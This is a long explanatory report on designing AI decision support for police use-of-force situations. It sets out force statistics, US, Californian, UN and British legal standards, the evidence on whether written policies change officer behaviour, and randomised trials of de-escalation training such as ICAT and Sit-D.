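# Designing AI decision support for police use-of-force situations

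## What happens in a use-of-force encounter and where AI could help

Use of force means physical coercion by a police officer, from holding someone by the arm to shooting them. Most police contacts involve no force. When officers do use it, they often decide within seconds, with partial information, about someone who may be frightened, ill, drunk or armed. Some people in policing, and some companies that sell to police, now propose using artificial intelligence to help with these decisions.

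The AI proposed for these encounters is mostly decision support, meaning a system that gives a person information or advice while the person keeps the decision. A satnav is decision support, because the driver can ignore the turn it suggests. How much such a system could help a police officer depends heavily on when it provides that help, so this section starts with how an encounter unfolds.

### One call, start to finish

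The following call and its timings are invented. On a weekday evening, a woman phones the emergency number about her brother. He hasn't slept for three days and is in the front garden, shouting at someone who isn't there. She thinks he has a kitchen knife because one that was on the counter earlier is gone, but she didn't see him take it.

The call-taker has perhaps four minutes with the caller, and more choices than anyone will have later in the evening. The officer who will end up in the garden doesn't yet know about the call. The call-taker can ask whether she has seen a blade, whether her brother takes medication, who else is nearby, and what usually calms him down. He can send an ambulance or, in some places, a crisis team. Stateline's *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years* describes US states that have expanded programmes to keep police out of nonviolent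 situations, on the view that a trained social worker may help a person in crisis more than an officer would. The mention of a knife may well rule out a crisis team here.

Next a dispatcher reduces a four-minute call to one line, "male, mental health, possible knife." The officer has a six-minute drive. In that time she can ask about earlier calls to the address, arrange to meet a second car, request a colleague with a Taser (an electric-shock weapon) and agree who will do the talking. But she is also driving fast, and her information is third-hand and can be wrong about the most important detail. *Deaths during or following police contact* (2026) is the annual count by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates such deaths in England and Wales. It describes a call to Thames Valley Police about a man with a gun at a railway station, but the man the officers met there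 had a knife.

The officer arrives and has about half a minute to choose where to stand. She can see a man about fifteen metres away, holding something in his right hand, down by his thigh. She can wait if she stays behind the car, but probably not if she has already walked onto the lawn. Her partner can act too, and so can the sister, who is at the window and knows him. If the officer's body-worn camera (a chest camera that records sound and video) streams video live, staff in a control room may also be watching.

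The officer then starts talking. Police trainers use the term de-escalation for talking, keeping distance and taking time so that an encounter ends with less force or none. This stage can last ten seconds or two hours, and the officer can partly control how long. She gives her name and asks for his. He doesn't answer, and she can't tell whether he is refusing or hasn't taken in the question. This ambiguity is common. According to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*, the resistance that US officers most often report in serious incidents is failure to obey spoken commands, or other passive resistance.

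Suppose that instead of sitting on the kerb while an ambulance is on its way, the man turns and runs at the officer. A running man covers fifteen metres in about three seconds. Only she and her partner can act in that time, and all she has to go on is the shape of something in his hand. At the railway station, body-worn video shows the man running at both officers with the knife, and one of them killed him with a single shot. In Norfolk, after a road collision, officers found a driver lying on a verge; witnesses had reported what looked like a handgun. Officers ordered him to drop his weapon, and two of them fired. Investigators recovered what appeared to be a gas-powered air gun. An officer can also judge the threat in front of her correctly without knowing who else her shots might hit. The IOPC also describes the 2025 attack on a synagogue in Greater Manchester, where officers shot dead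 an attacker who had a knife and seemed to be wearing a bomb. Two men inside the building were also hurt, apparently by police bullets, and one of them died.

The review comes last and may take months. Supervisors, investigators, lawyers and perhaps a court have the recording of the phone call, the witnesses, the object itself and video they can stop on a single frame. They also know how the encounter ended, which the officer did not, and American courts try to allow for this by asking whether the force was "objectively reasonable". Reviewers can change the training and the rules for later calls.

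### How often police use force

The best national figure for the United States comes from a federal household survey. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) reports that about 49.2 million residents aged 16 or over had contact with police in 2022, and that 748,800 of them, or 1.5%, experienced nonfatal force or the threat of it. The share was 3.7% among Black people who had contact with police and 1.4% among white people who did. The definition is broad and includes handcuffing, grabbing and pointing a gun as well as blows and shots. The survey covers only people living in ordinary households, so it leaves out anyone in jail or another institution and anyone who died.

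The usual source for deaths is the campaigning group Campaign Zero, which works from public records and news reports. Its *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) counts at least 1,314 people killed by police that year, 5% fewer than the year before and the first fall in six years. Stateline notes that the total includes some accidental deaths and leaves out deaths during immigration enforcement. Late additions could narrow the fall, since Campaign Zero raised its 2024 figure from 1,365 to 1,383 after first publishing it. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), a news article on the same database from a month earlier, called 2025 the deadliest year since 2013. It also reported that at least 116 of the people killed in 2025 died after officers responded to erratic behaviour or a mental health crisis, the sort of call described above.

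American data on police use of force are weakest on injuries. The FBI's national collection covers only incidents in which someone died or was seriously injured, or an officer fired at somebody. USAFacts reports that in 2025 about 30% of these incidents were fatal, 60% caused serious injury and 10% involved gunfire that hurt nobody. The total number of incidents is unknown because reporting is voluntary, and the FBI withholds national totals until participating agencies employ 80% of US officers. They currently employ 78%, so there is no official count of how many people American police seriously injure each year. States that require reports may define force just as narrowly. The California Department of Justice (2026) warns that its annual figures cover only shootings, deaths and serious injuries, so they exclude a man who is left with bruises after officers wrestle him to the ground and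 handcuff him.

Police forces in England and Wales have to record every use of force, even handcuffing someone who holds out his wrists. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) gives 812,449 reports for the year to March 2025. Each report covers one officer using force on one person, so two officers holding one man make two reports. From the 39% of reports good enough to check, the statisticians estimate that the number of people is about 73% of the number of reports. If the rest follow the same pattern, force was used on roughly 590,000 people. Handcuffing accounts for half of all the tactics in the reports, and two thirds of the handcuffing was compliant. Officers recorded aiming a firearm 6,884 times and firing one four times. In 22% of reports, the person said they had a mental health condition or the officer thought they did. Outside London, Black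 people experienced force at 3.4 times the rate of white people, measured against the resident population.

Even this count is incomplete. The total rose 9% in a year, and the Home Office thinks better recording explains much of the rise. Officers have to record injuries, but nobody can link an injury to the tactic that caused it. Deaths are much rarer than in the United States, which has five to six times the population. The IOPC recorded four fatal police shootings in the year to March 2026, compared with an average of three. According to an IOPC news release, someone had used force in 28 of the deaths it recorded that year, including the shootings, though restraint before a death did not necessarily contribute to it.

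Officers also face danger, and any system that advises them to wait has to account for it. According to FBI figures reported by WHMI, a Michigan radio station, 53 US officers were killed in the line of duty in 2025, excluding accidents, and more than 90,000 were assaulted.

### Alerts, errors and base rates

Suppose the officer in the garden had software that could analyse her camera's video and send unprompted alerts, such as "possible knife". If the man is holding a phone, that alert is a false alarm, and it can lead her to raise her gun at someone who is no threat. If he is holding a knife and the software sends no alert, that is a miss. A miss does most damage to an officer who has come to rely on the alerts and assumes she is safe when there isn't one.

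How many of each to expect depends on the base rate, the share of monitored encounters in which the thing looked for is present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a knife out in ten of every thousand encounters, and that the software wrongly flags a knife in 2% of the other 990. Even if it catches all ten real knives, it will also raise about twenty false alarms, so about two out of three alerts will be wrong.

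Base rates for police use of force are low and depend on how force is defined. Humberside Police's *Use of Force* summary, from the north of England, puts the share of incidents involving force in 2024/25 at under 8.6% under the British definition, which includes compliant handcuffing. The share involving gunfire would be a tiny fraction of that. A designer who applies a base rate from one country's statistics to cameras in another can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

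### Before, during and after

AI could help before, during and after an encounter. Before the officer arrives, it could gather and sort what the officer hears on the way, which is the proposed role of the digital partner described below. On the scene, connected body cameras can already stream live video to a real-time crime centre, where police staff watch cameras and pass information to officers, according to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026). Afterwards, AI can search the recordings, most of which nobody watches. The same article reports that Spokane County, Washington, received a federal award of almost $1 million for software that finds arrests, pursuits and uses of force in footage.

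Police Chief Magazine's *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making* (Kenneth Kushner, April 2024) gives the fullest picture of what advocates hope for. In its scenario, a rookie officer is driving to a public beach where a shirtless man covered in blood is waving a knife and screaming that he wants to kill people. Her partner is a program called the Police Artificial Intelligent Assistant, or P.A.I.T. She asks it about the man's history with the police and how she might calm him. It searches department reports and the open web for what worked with him and in similar incidents. It also uses drone pictures to suggest where to park, reminds her of the newest law on force against people with edged weapons, and passes on tips from veteran officers.

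The scene is attractive, and much of it is modest. The officer gets all the advice while she is still in the car, and the scene ends before she opens the door. She has minutes to consider the advice, she can ask a second question, and she can see for herself when she arrives if the program is wrong about the parking spot.

Kushner goes beyond the article's opening scene and imagines the assistant's role stretching from supplying information "up to providing a decision as needed in an emergency", which is no longer decision support. He grants that this would take away the human decision, which is what people most praise and most condemn in policing. He also warns that a program with access to criminal databases and facial recognition might generate its own grounds for stopping someone, with officers merely carrying out the stop. He adds that the program might be biased, and that officers who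 rely on it may not know what to do when it fails.

Most departments are far from using AI decision support in use-of-force encounters. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) describes a session with 217 law enforcement attendees at a police accreditation conference, where 38% said their agency was using AI of any kind and another 32% said it was testing or evaluating it. The institute, a research body that works with police, contrasts what most agencies can attain with "hyped up futuristic visions" and advises them to start with uses that involve no life-and-death decisions.

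### The last three seconds

That advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover the moments that make people want the technology. People propose a digital partner because officers shoot people who turn out to be holding air guns, and because people with knives do sometimes run at officers. These are also the moments with the least time for help. A spoken warning of "possible knife" takes about one of the three seconds the officer has, and she must still hear it, believe it and change what she does.

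Whether force was necessary is often disputed. Drug Policy Facts' *Threat or Use of Force By Police Against the Public* quotes the 2020 round of the federal household survey, in which 46% of people who had met with force or the threat of it during a recent stop or traffic accident thought it excessive and 31% thought it necessary. Officers' own reports don't settle the matter. In England and Wales, officers gave protecting themselves from violence as a reason for using force in 61% of reports. Yet where they also answered a new question about what violence was involved, 47% of the answers were "no violence". Fewer than half of the reports had an answer, and an officer may use force to prevent violence from starting, so both figures can be accurate. But to train software on these encounters, someone would have to label the force in each one as needed or not. This evidence suggests that the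 officer and the person subjected to force would often choose different labels.

However, the three seconds depend on where the officer parked, whether she waited for the second car, and whether anyone told her that the report of a knife was a guess. A system that helped with those things would have minutes instead of seconds to work with, and it would be dealing with questions that can be answered. In the invented call, the most useful prompt might have been one on the call-taker's screen suggesting that he ask the sister whether she had actually seen a knife.

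## Choosing the use-of-force rule the system will support

A prompt to ask whether the sister saw a knife reflects someone's decision that the answer matters, even if the prompt looks neutral. It matters because an officer may shoot someone who is about to kill but not someone who is only shouting in a garden. Any system that advises on force has a rule like this built in, even if all it does is choose which facts to show. The possible rules differ most in how they treat the minutes before force is used, which is also when a system has the best chance of helping.

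### The American minimum

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures, sets the minimum standard that every American police department must require of its officers. Shooting someone counts as a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Memphis officer who had answered a burglary call. He shone his flashlight on Edward Garner at a back fence, saw no weapon and was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. When Garner began to climb, the officer shot him in the back of the head to stop him from escaping. Tennessee law allowed this. The Court held that officers may shoot to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause, meaning solid factual grounds, to believe the suspect poses a real danger of killing or seriously injuring someone. Officers must also give a warning where feasible.

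*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and Graham suffered a broken foot in the encounter. The Supreme Court held that force must be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. Judges weigh how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to get away. They may not use hindsight. FLETC's *Part II*, from the US government's law enforcement training centres, shows that this applies whether hindsight would help or hurt the officer. Nobody could hold it against the officer that nothing turned out to have happened in the shop, which probably helped him. But if he had learned the next day that Graham had a violent record,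 he could not have used that to justify the force.

Some lower courts then narrowed the test to the moment of danger. In 2016 a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, with his head above the roof and no view inside, fired twice and killed him. The first shot came two seconds after the jump. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, and ruled for him. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Courts must also consider earlier events, which may help either side because they can make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. The Court did not decide whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" counts against him, so the ruling doesn't settle how much weight the jump carries.

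### Stricter rules

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 392* (2019) replaced "reasonable" with "necessary" in the standard for deadly force. An officer may use it only when she reasonably believes it is necessary to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to catch certain dangerous people fleeing after a violent felony. A threat is "imminent" only if the person appears to have the ability, the opportunity and the intent to do the harm immediately. Fear of future harm is not enough, "no matter how great the likelihood of the harm". The officer's conduct before the shooting is part of the circumstances considered. She may not shoot someone who is a danger only to himself. The California Legislature's *California Penal Code § 835a*, as amended from January 2026, still contains the words "only when necessary".

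The California rule is less strict than the word "necessary" suggests. A court considers, without hindsight, what a reasonable officer would have believed, and the officer has no duty to retreat. For nondeadly force, such as handcuffing or wrestling someone to the ground, the test is still whether the force was objectively reasonable.

The United Nations' 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* are worded more strictly. Officers should try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may intentionally kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles are not a treaty, so an officer does not break the law merely by breaching them.

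Officers in England and Wales may use reasonable force to prevent crime, make an arrest or defend themselves or others. At a criminal trial, the jury decides whether the force was reasonable given the facts as the officer honestly believed them to be, even if she was mistaken. This is more generous to the officer than the American test, under which a mistake must be reasonable.

British police also learn the National Decision Model. The officer gathers information, assesses the threat, considers her powers and the policy, identifies options, then acts and reviews the result, guided throughout by a code of ethics. She repeats the steps when the facts change. Of all the candidates, this model is the easiest to imagine as software because it is a list of things to find out. But it contains no threshold for shooting, so a system built on it would still need one of the other rules.

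Designers should also know that under European human rights law, a state can violate the right to life even when the officers who fired are not at fault. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar by British soldiers. The soldiers' briefing had led them to believe the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects had no detonator and no weapons on them. The court did not fault the soldiers, who honestly believed what they had been told. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the state had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

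### One garden under two rules

The man in the invented call might be holding a kitchen knife that the officer can see. While he stands still fifteen metres away and she is behind the car, she is not allowed to shoot him under either the constitutional minimum or California's statute. If he runs at her with the knife raised, she is allowed to shoot under both.

Now suppose she leaves the car, walks across the lawn shouting at him to drop the knife, and stops three metres away. A second car is a minute away. He turns towards her and takes one step, with the knife still down by his thigh, and she fires.

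She would probably win under the constitutional test. A man with a knife who ignores commands and steps forward at that distance is an immediate threat on most readings. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Barnes*, judges would also have to consider the earlier minutes, including what the dispatcher told her about his mental health. The justices left open whether her walk across the lawn counts against her.

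In California the same shot is harder to defend. The man may have turned only because someone was shouting at him, in which case it is doubtful that he seemed to intend an immediate attack. The officer could also have stayed behind the car for another minute. The California Legislature made the officer's conduct part of the test, and declared that officers shall use other available resources where that is reasonably safe and feasible. In her defence, she had no duty to retreat and a man three metres away can reach her in about a second, but much of the case would still be about why she was standing there.

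A designer who encodes only the constitutional minimum has little reason to make the system speak as the officer leaves her car, since that standard leaves her free to walk onto the lawn. Under the California rule, "second car one minute away" bears directly on whether a later shot was necessary, so the system would tell her while she could still choose to wait.

### Why "reasonable" is hard to program

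The Supreme Court has ruled out treating the considerations in *Graham* as a formula that scores the crime, the threat and the resistance and compares the total with a limit, although such a formula would be easy to program. In the passage that FLETC teaches, reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application", and in *Barnes* the Court repeated that there is no "on/off switch". The rule it rejected in *Barnes* would have suited software well, because a judge examined only two seconds of the encounter and decided only whether the officer was in danger.

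Courts also judge reasonableness after the event, with witnesses and months to decide, whereas a system giving advice would have to predict that judgment before the event was over. The court bases its judgment on what the officer knew and perceived at the time, which may differ from the information the system has. A chest camera may clearly record a man's phone while the officer is watching his face. A database may hold ten years of his medical history when all she has heard is "male, mental health, possible knife". Software could therefore assess the man correctly but still misjudge whether the officer acted reasonably.

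Training a model on past judgments wouldn't solve this. The law allows a range of reasonable responses, so two officers could respond differently in the same garden and both act lawfully. Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample of police encounters, because they come mostly from people who were hurt and could find a lawyer.

An alert would also change the facts that the court later considers, because a warning of "possible knife" would become part of what the officer knew. If the object turns out to be a phone, the false alarm might make a mistaken shooting look reasonable, and therefore lawful.

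Software can more easily track the smaller facts that inform the judgment, such as whether anyone has given a warning, how far away the second car is, and whether the caller described a danger to other people or only to the man himself. An officer or a reviewer can check each of these facts, and the system can report them without determining whether force is justified.

### Do written rules change what officers do?

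The best-known evidence is from New York, where the city's police department ordered officers in August 1972 to try every other reasonable means before firing. The department also banned warning shots and most shooting at moving vehicles, and set up a senior board to review every shot. According to the Police Executive Research Forum (2020), a police research and policy organisation, the police union strenuously objected that the policy would endanger officers.

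James Fyfe, then at the city's police academy, examined 3,827 reports by officers who had fired their guns between 1971 and 1975. In *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (1978), he found that the average number of officers firing fell about 30%, from 18.4 a week before the order to 12.9 after it. Shootings to prevent or end a crime, mostly at people running away, fell from 3.9 a week to 0.6. The union's fear did not come true, as injuries to officers in the incidents he studied fell from 4.4 a week to 2.5, and deaths from one every five weeks to one every ten.

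Part of the 30% fall came from the end of warning shots. Excluding officers who fired only warning shots, Fyfe's counts fell from 14.6 a week to 12.4, about 15%. Officers also changed what they reported. After the ban, Fyfe found a surprising rise in reports of accidental shots into the air by officers who had "tripped on curbs" while chasing suspects. The board usually sent officers who reported accidental shots for retraining, but recommended discipline for those who admitted to warning shots. Deaths and woundings are harder to relabel, and they fell too. Police killed 1.6 people a week before the order and 1.0 after it, and wounded 3.9 a week before and 2.3 after.

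Fyfe had no comparison city, and shootings had been climbing to a peak just before the order, so some fall was likely anyway. A drop in violent crime is a poor explanation for the fall, because arrests for violent felonies kept rising and murders stayed fairly level. The fall in officer deaths is less convincing, since assassination attempts by the Black Liberation Army, a radical group, were most frequent in the earlier period. The biggest problem for a designer is that the rule and the review board were introduced together. By August 1976 the board had decided 2,155 cases and recommended discipline in about 8% of them and criminal charges in about 1%. The study can't show what the written rule would have done without the board, and software that repeats a rule supplies only the written part.

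Fyfe's later *Police Shooting* (1988) supports the same conclusion. It compared ten large jurisdictions and concluded that differences in local conditions did not explain their different shooting rates, while departments' policies and philosophies seemed to matter a good deal. The longer New York trend is less useful as evidence, because too much else changed in the city over those decades to credit one order. Shots fired by the city's police fell from 2,510 in 1972 to an average of 343 a year in 2008–2010, according to the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP).

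*The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force* (Tennenbaum, 1994) compared killings by police nationwide before and after the *Garner* ruling, using 4,733 killings that police forces reported to the FBI from 1976 to 1988. Using a time-series model, which allows for each month's number tending to resemble the last, it estimated that killings fell 16% after the ruling, from 29.4 a month to 24.7. The total number of criminal homicides barely changed, so a general drop in violence or in reporting is an unlikely cause.

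The fall was 24% in states whose laws the ruling made unconstitutional and 13% in the others. Tennenbaum thinks that departments everywhere tightened their policies beyond what the justices required, which would explain the fall in the second group. Some other national change could also explain it, in which case the ruling's own effect is closer to the gap between the two groups, about 11 percentage points. He also warns about the labels used to record the reasons for shootings. In Memphis, after a policy change, shootings recorded as "apprehend suspect" fell by 59% and those recorded as "defend life" rose by 92%, but the total did not fall.

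Legislatures had little to do with the national fall. An earlier study that Tennenbaum cites found that only four of the 22 states whose laws the ruling affected had amended them. *The Impact of State Laws on Officer-Involved Deaths (OIDs)* (Steele and Qi, 2024) compared states from 2013 to 2019, using a legal analysis of how tightly each state restricts force and data on deaths compiled largely from media reports. It also found that state law mattered little. Population and violent crime strongly predicted the number and rate of deaths, while legal restrictions had a negligible effect. However, fifty states is a small sample, and deaths are too rare to reveal changes in lesser force. A state's law may also make little difference where departments already have stricter policies. California's statute came too late to affect these figures.

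Evidence on the newest rules is thin. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, many American departments and states adopted duties to de-escalate, bans on neck holds, and duties to intervene, which oblige an officer to stop a colleague using excessive force. Steele and Qi write that the proposed reforms have little evidence behind them, and their data end before this wave of rule changes. Where several of these rules were adopted together, in a year of mass protests and a pandemic, the effect of any one is hard to isolate. A ban on neck holds might reduce neck holds but leave the total amount of force unchanged, if officers switch to other kinds of force. Trials of de-escalation training are stronger evidence, but they test the training rather than a written duty to de-escalate.

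Most police force involves no gun. The main study of such force is *Police Use Of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017), which examined 3,340 use-of-force incidents in three US agencies with policies of differing strictness. It found that officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily. With only three agencies, it is hard to separate the effect of policy from other differences between them, including supervisors, training and hiring.

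*William Terrill*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the researcher's work, describes a wider project by Terrill and other colleagues. It reports that 80% of agencies use some kind of force continuum, which ranks types of force from a light hold upwards. Agencies order the levels differently, however, and the researchers found no policy that was best on every outcome. A designer who copies one agency's continuum into a product for others would therefore give some officers the wrong rule. Programmers may be tempted to do so because a continuum can give each level of resistance its own permitted response.

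### The legal minimum or the department's policy

A company selling across the United States has good reasons to encode the constitutional minimum. It applies in every state, it rarely changes, and one version of the product would serve every customer. Officers also have a reason to prefer it, because a system built on a stricter policy might recommend holding back when the law would let an officer defend herself, and she would bear the physical risk.

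But the minimum is a poor guide to what her department expects. In *Garner*, the Supreme Court cited a survey in which 86.8% of police policies did not allow officers to shoot a felon merely for fleeing, though many states still did. New York's review board had a category for shootings that were lawful but still deserved discipline. Department rules can also be stricter than the law on lesser force. The San Diego County Sheriff's Department's *Legal Affairs Update* (2019) compares California's new statute, which requires force used to make an arrest to be reasonable, with the department's own rule, which also requires it to be necessary. A system built on the statute could label a takedown as allowed when the sheriff's policy forbids it.

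Studies of behaviour also favour the department's policy, though not by a wide margin. Behaviour changed most clearly where a department set the rule and checked whether officers followed it, while differences in state law alone had little visible effect. The drawback is that someone has to rewrite the system for each department and update it whenever the policy changes. Officers from neighbouring forces may also arrive at the same incident under different rules.

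On balance, a designer should encode the department's policy and use it mainly in the minutes before force, when advice like "wait for the second car" is useful. In the last three seconds, the officer's right to defend herself matters more than any refinement in the policy, and a message about what the policy permits could slow her down. The law still has to limit what the policy allows. The officer who shot Edward Garner was following his department's rules, which were slightly stricter than Tennessee's statute but still allowed him to shoot an unarmed, fleeing burglary suspect.

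## Choosing the officer behaviour to support: evidence from training

A department's policy may require the officer in the garden to use time and distance where she safely can, but she must still decide how to spend her half minute behind the car. She could repeat her question, move further back, ask her partner to stop shouting, or consider whether the man can take in what she says. A designer writing prompts for that half minute needs to know which habits lead to less force. The closest evidence comes from training trials, in which researchers teach officers a set of habits and then count how often those officers use force.

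Police departments adopted de-escalation training long before anyone had tested it on police. In *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) cite a 2020 review that found 64 evaluations of such training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none involving police. By March 2026 they had found only eight sound studies of what officers did in the field after training. These studies covered six courses, of which only Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) and Situational Decision-making (Sit-D) reduced force. Robin Engel led the main ICAT trials, so she isn't a disinterested judge of that course, although their paper also includes her own null result from Cincinnati.

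### How a stepped-wedge trial works

The simplest fair test of a course is to train a randomly chosen half of a department's officers and compare them with the other half. This is hard in a working police department. Engel told the Police Executive Research Forum that everyone expects to get the training, particularly if it turns out to help, and that pairing a trained officer with an untrained one "contaminates the experiment".

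The ICAT trials in Louisville and Indianapolis therefore used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group gets the training, one after another in a random order. For example, a city with three police districts might train North in spring, East in summer and South in autumn. Researchers can then compare North with the two untrained districts in early summer, and North and East with South in early autumn. A heatwave or a new police chief would affect all three districts at once, so if force falls in each district soon after its own training, the training is the more likely cause.

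The comparison gets weaker as the trial goes on, because no untrained district remains once South has been trained. From then on, researchers can only compare each district with its own past, which mixes the effect of training with the effects of anything else that changed in the city. There are also few districts, so an unusual year in one can shift the result.

### ICAT in Louisville and Indianapolis

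The Police Executive Research Forum developed ICAT in 2016 for encounters with people in crisis who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. According to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, the idea came from a ceremony in Scotland where new police recruits graduated without firearms. The forum's director, Chuck Wexler, reasoned that "a knife in Glasgow and a knife in Detroit is still a knife", and wondered what Americans could learn from officers who had to manage without shooting. He proposed using time and distance to slow encounters down, as American SWAT teams already did.

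CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes the course's seven modules. Officers learn a five-step decision model similar to Britain's National Decision Model. They learn to plan on the way to a call, to recognise someone in crisis, and to listen to understand rather than just to reply. On the scene, they take a "tactical pause" to work out a plan, if it is safe, and keep a "reactionary gap", enough distance to give them time to react. The course also covers teamwork, people who want the police to kill them, and stepping in before a colleague makes a mistake.

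Engel told a National Institute of Justice conference that many officers feared this would teach them to hesitate and that they would die as a result.

Louisville's police department trained 1,049 officers between February and November 2019. Researchers sorted its nine patrol divisions into three groups with similar crime and arrest rates, and the groups were trained in random order. Commanders had to report any force that went beyond a simple control hold, and any force that led to an injury or a complaint of injury. In 2018, before the training, officers used such force on 458 people, and the reports recorded 124 injuries to members of the public and 80 to officers. After the training, the number of people subjected to such force fell 28.1%, injuries to the public fell 26.3% and injuries to officers fell 36%.

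These effects are large for a two-day course, but the timetable is a reason for caution. The first group finished in mid-May and the last started in early September, so there were less than four months in which some divisions had completed the course and others had not begun. For the other months, the estimate depends more on each division's own past, adjusted for season and year. The study also ran to the end of April 2020, by which time the pandemic had changed police work.

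*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial of the course, in Indianapolis, where 1,563 officers in six districts took it between May 2022 and May 2023. The department was short of staff and cut the course to eight hours by dropping the role-play. Over the following year, the number of people subjected to force fell 19.6% and the number injured fell 25.2%. Over 18 months the falls were 18.3% and 21.8%, although by then no untrained district remained for comparison. Injuries to officers did not change significantly, so the trial doesn't confirm that ICAT makes officers safer, but it also doesn't support the fear that the course gets them hurt.

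Arrests also fell, by 15.3%. Officers often use force while arresting someone, so fewer arrests would mean less force even if officers behaved as before. Force fell to 80.4% of its earlier level and arrests to 84.7%, so force per arrest fell by only about 5%. Engel and colleagues therefore put the training's own effect on force between 5.0% and 19.6%. The higher figure is fairer if arrests fell because officers who had learned to slow down found other ways to settle calls, and the lower one is fairer if the department had too few officers to make as many arrests.

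Officers' use of force stayed down after the course, but many of the changes in their attitudes faded. Straight after the course, 69% called it useful, but only 54% did four months later, and attitudes to using force had often returned to their earlier levels. Attitudes to people in crisis remained better than before the course. Only about a third of patrol officers answered the later survey, so these figures are rough. A designer who judges a tool by asking officers whether they like it could easily be misled.

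Indianapolis also supported the course in other ways. It had already put de-escalation into its other training, and its use-of-force reports now include a question about which de-escalation tactics the officer used. Officers who felt that colleagues and supervisors supported the ICAT skills said they used them more with people in crisis. Yet fewer than a quarter of supervisors often did anything specific to reinforce the skills. Louisville had the same problem, and the National Institute of Justice reports that the decision model, which is central to the course, faded fastest there.

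### Sit-D in Chicago

ICAT teaches officers how to manage an encounter, while Sit-D teaches them to question their first reading of it. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) begins with the example of an officer in a dark alley who sees a glint in a shouting man's hand, which might be a gun, a bottle or a phone. Under stress and time pressure, people tend to settle on their first explanation and then notice whatever fits it. The researchers designed Sit-D to counter this tendency and tested it with Chicago's police department.

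The course has four sessions of four hours, usually several weeks apart. Officers learn to recognise common errors, such as assuming the worst, taking a person's behaviour as an insult, or sticking to a judgment after the facts have changed. In an exercise called the "camera view", they describe only what a camera could record, such as a man turning his back, and not what they infer, such as that he means it as disrespect. Officers also go through about twelve scenarios in a simulator, where a trainer controls the replies of life-sized figures on a screen. Afterwards the trainers ask what else could have explained the person's behaviour. About 40% of the scenarios involve no threat, so officers can't succeed by always expecting an attack.

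The trial randomly assigned 1,059 of its 2,070 officers to Sit-D, with a separate draw within each unit and shift. The others took the department's usual courses. Over the next four months, officers in the comparison group recorded 38 uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers per month. Officers assigned to Sit-D recorded about nine fewer, a difference of 23%.

The 23% estimate is less certain than it looks. It excludes lethal force because the whole sample had only 20 such incidents in a year. When Dube and colleagues added lethal force to the total, the estimated fall was 19%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The effect also seems to fade. It averaged 12% over a full year, and the estimates for the later months alone were too imprecise to distinguish from either no effect or the original 23%. The researchers conclude that officers would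 need refresher training during the year.

The tests of how officers think are more convincing because they show that the course changed what it was designed to change. Four months after training, officers watched a video in which police stop a driver who immediately jumps out of his car. Sit-D officers were more likely than other officers to suggest that he might need help. When they looked at ambiguous photographs, they remembered more details that contradicted their own conclusion. When a gunman in another video dropped his weapon and raised his hands, they lowered their threat assessment more than other officers did.

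The trained officers also decided faster, which the researchers had not expected. In the simulator, they were more likely than other officers to shoot people who posed a direct and deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot anyone else. So considering other explanations did not make them hesitate when they had to act. Dube and colleagues suggest that officers who have already thought of the alternatives need less time to choose between them.

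Two other field results are encouraging. Arrests of Black people fell 11%, with no clear change for other groups, even though the course spends little time on race. Officers assigned to Sit-D took about half as many days off for injuries in the first four months. But the researchers hadn't planned to test injuries, and the days off include those for injuries from falls and car crashes.

### Courses that did not reduce force

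Engel and Cherkauskas's eight studies look like this side by side:

| Course and place | Officers trained | Hours | Effect on force | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT, Louisville | 1,049 | 16 | down 28% | public down 26%, officers down 36% |
| ICAT, Indianapolis | 1,563 | 8 | down 20% | public down 25%, officers no clear change |
| ICAT, Camden County, New Jersey | 432 | not stated | down 40% against other departments | not measured |
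| Sit-D, Chicago | about 1,000 | 16 | down 23%, non-lethal only | officers' days off down 48% |
| PATROL, Tempe | 216 | 10 | no overall change | public down 58%, officers no clear change |
| Basic Skills of Influence, Virginia Beach | 294 | 11 | no change | not measured |
| T3, Fayetteville and Tucson | 451 | 13 to 27 | no change | not measured |
| DTC, Cincinnati | 893 | 12 | no change | no change |

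Camden's 40% fall in force compared with 36 other New Jersey departments is the largest in the table, but also one of the least reliable. When the researcher compared individual officers within Camden, ICAT had no significant effect on serious force, so something else about Camden may have produced the difference.

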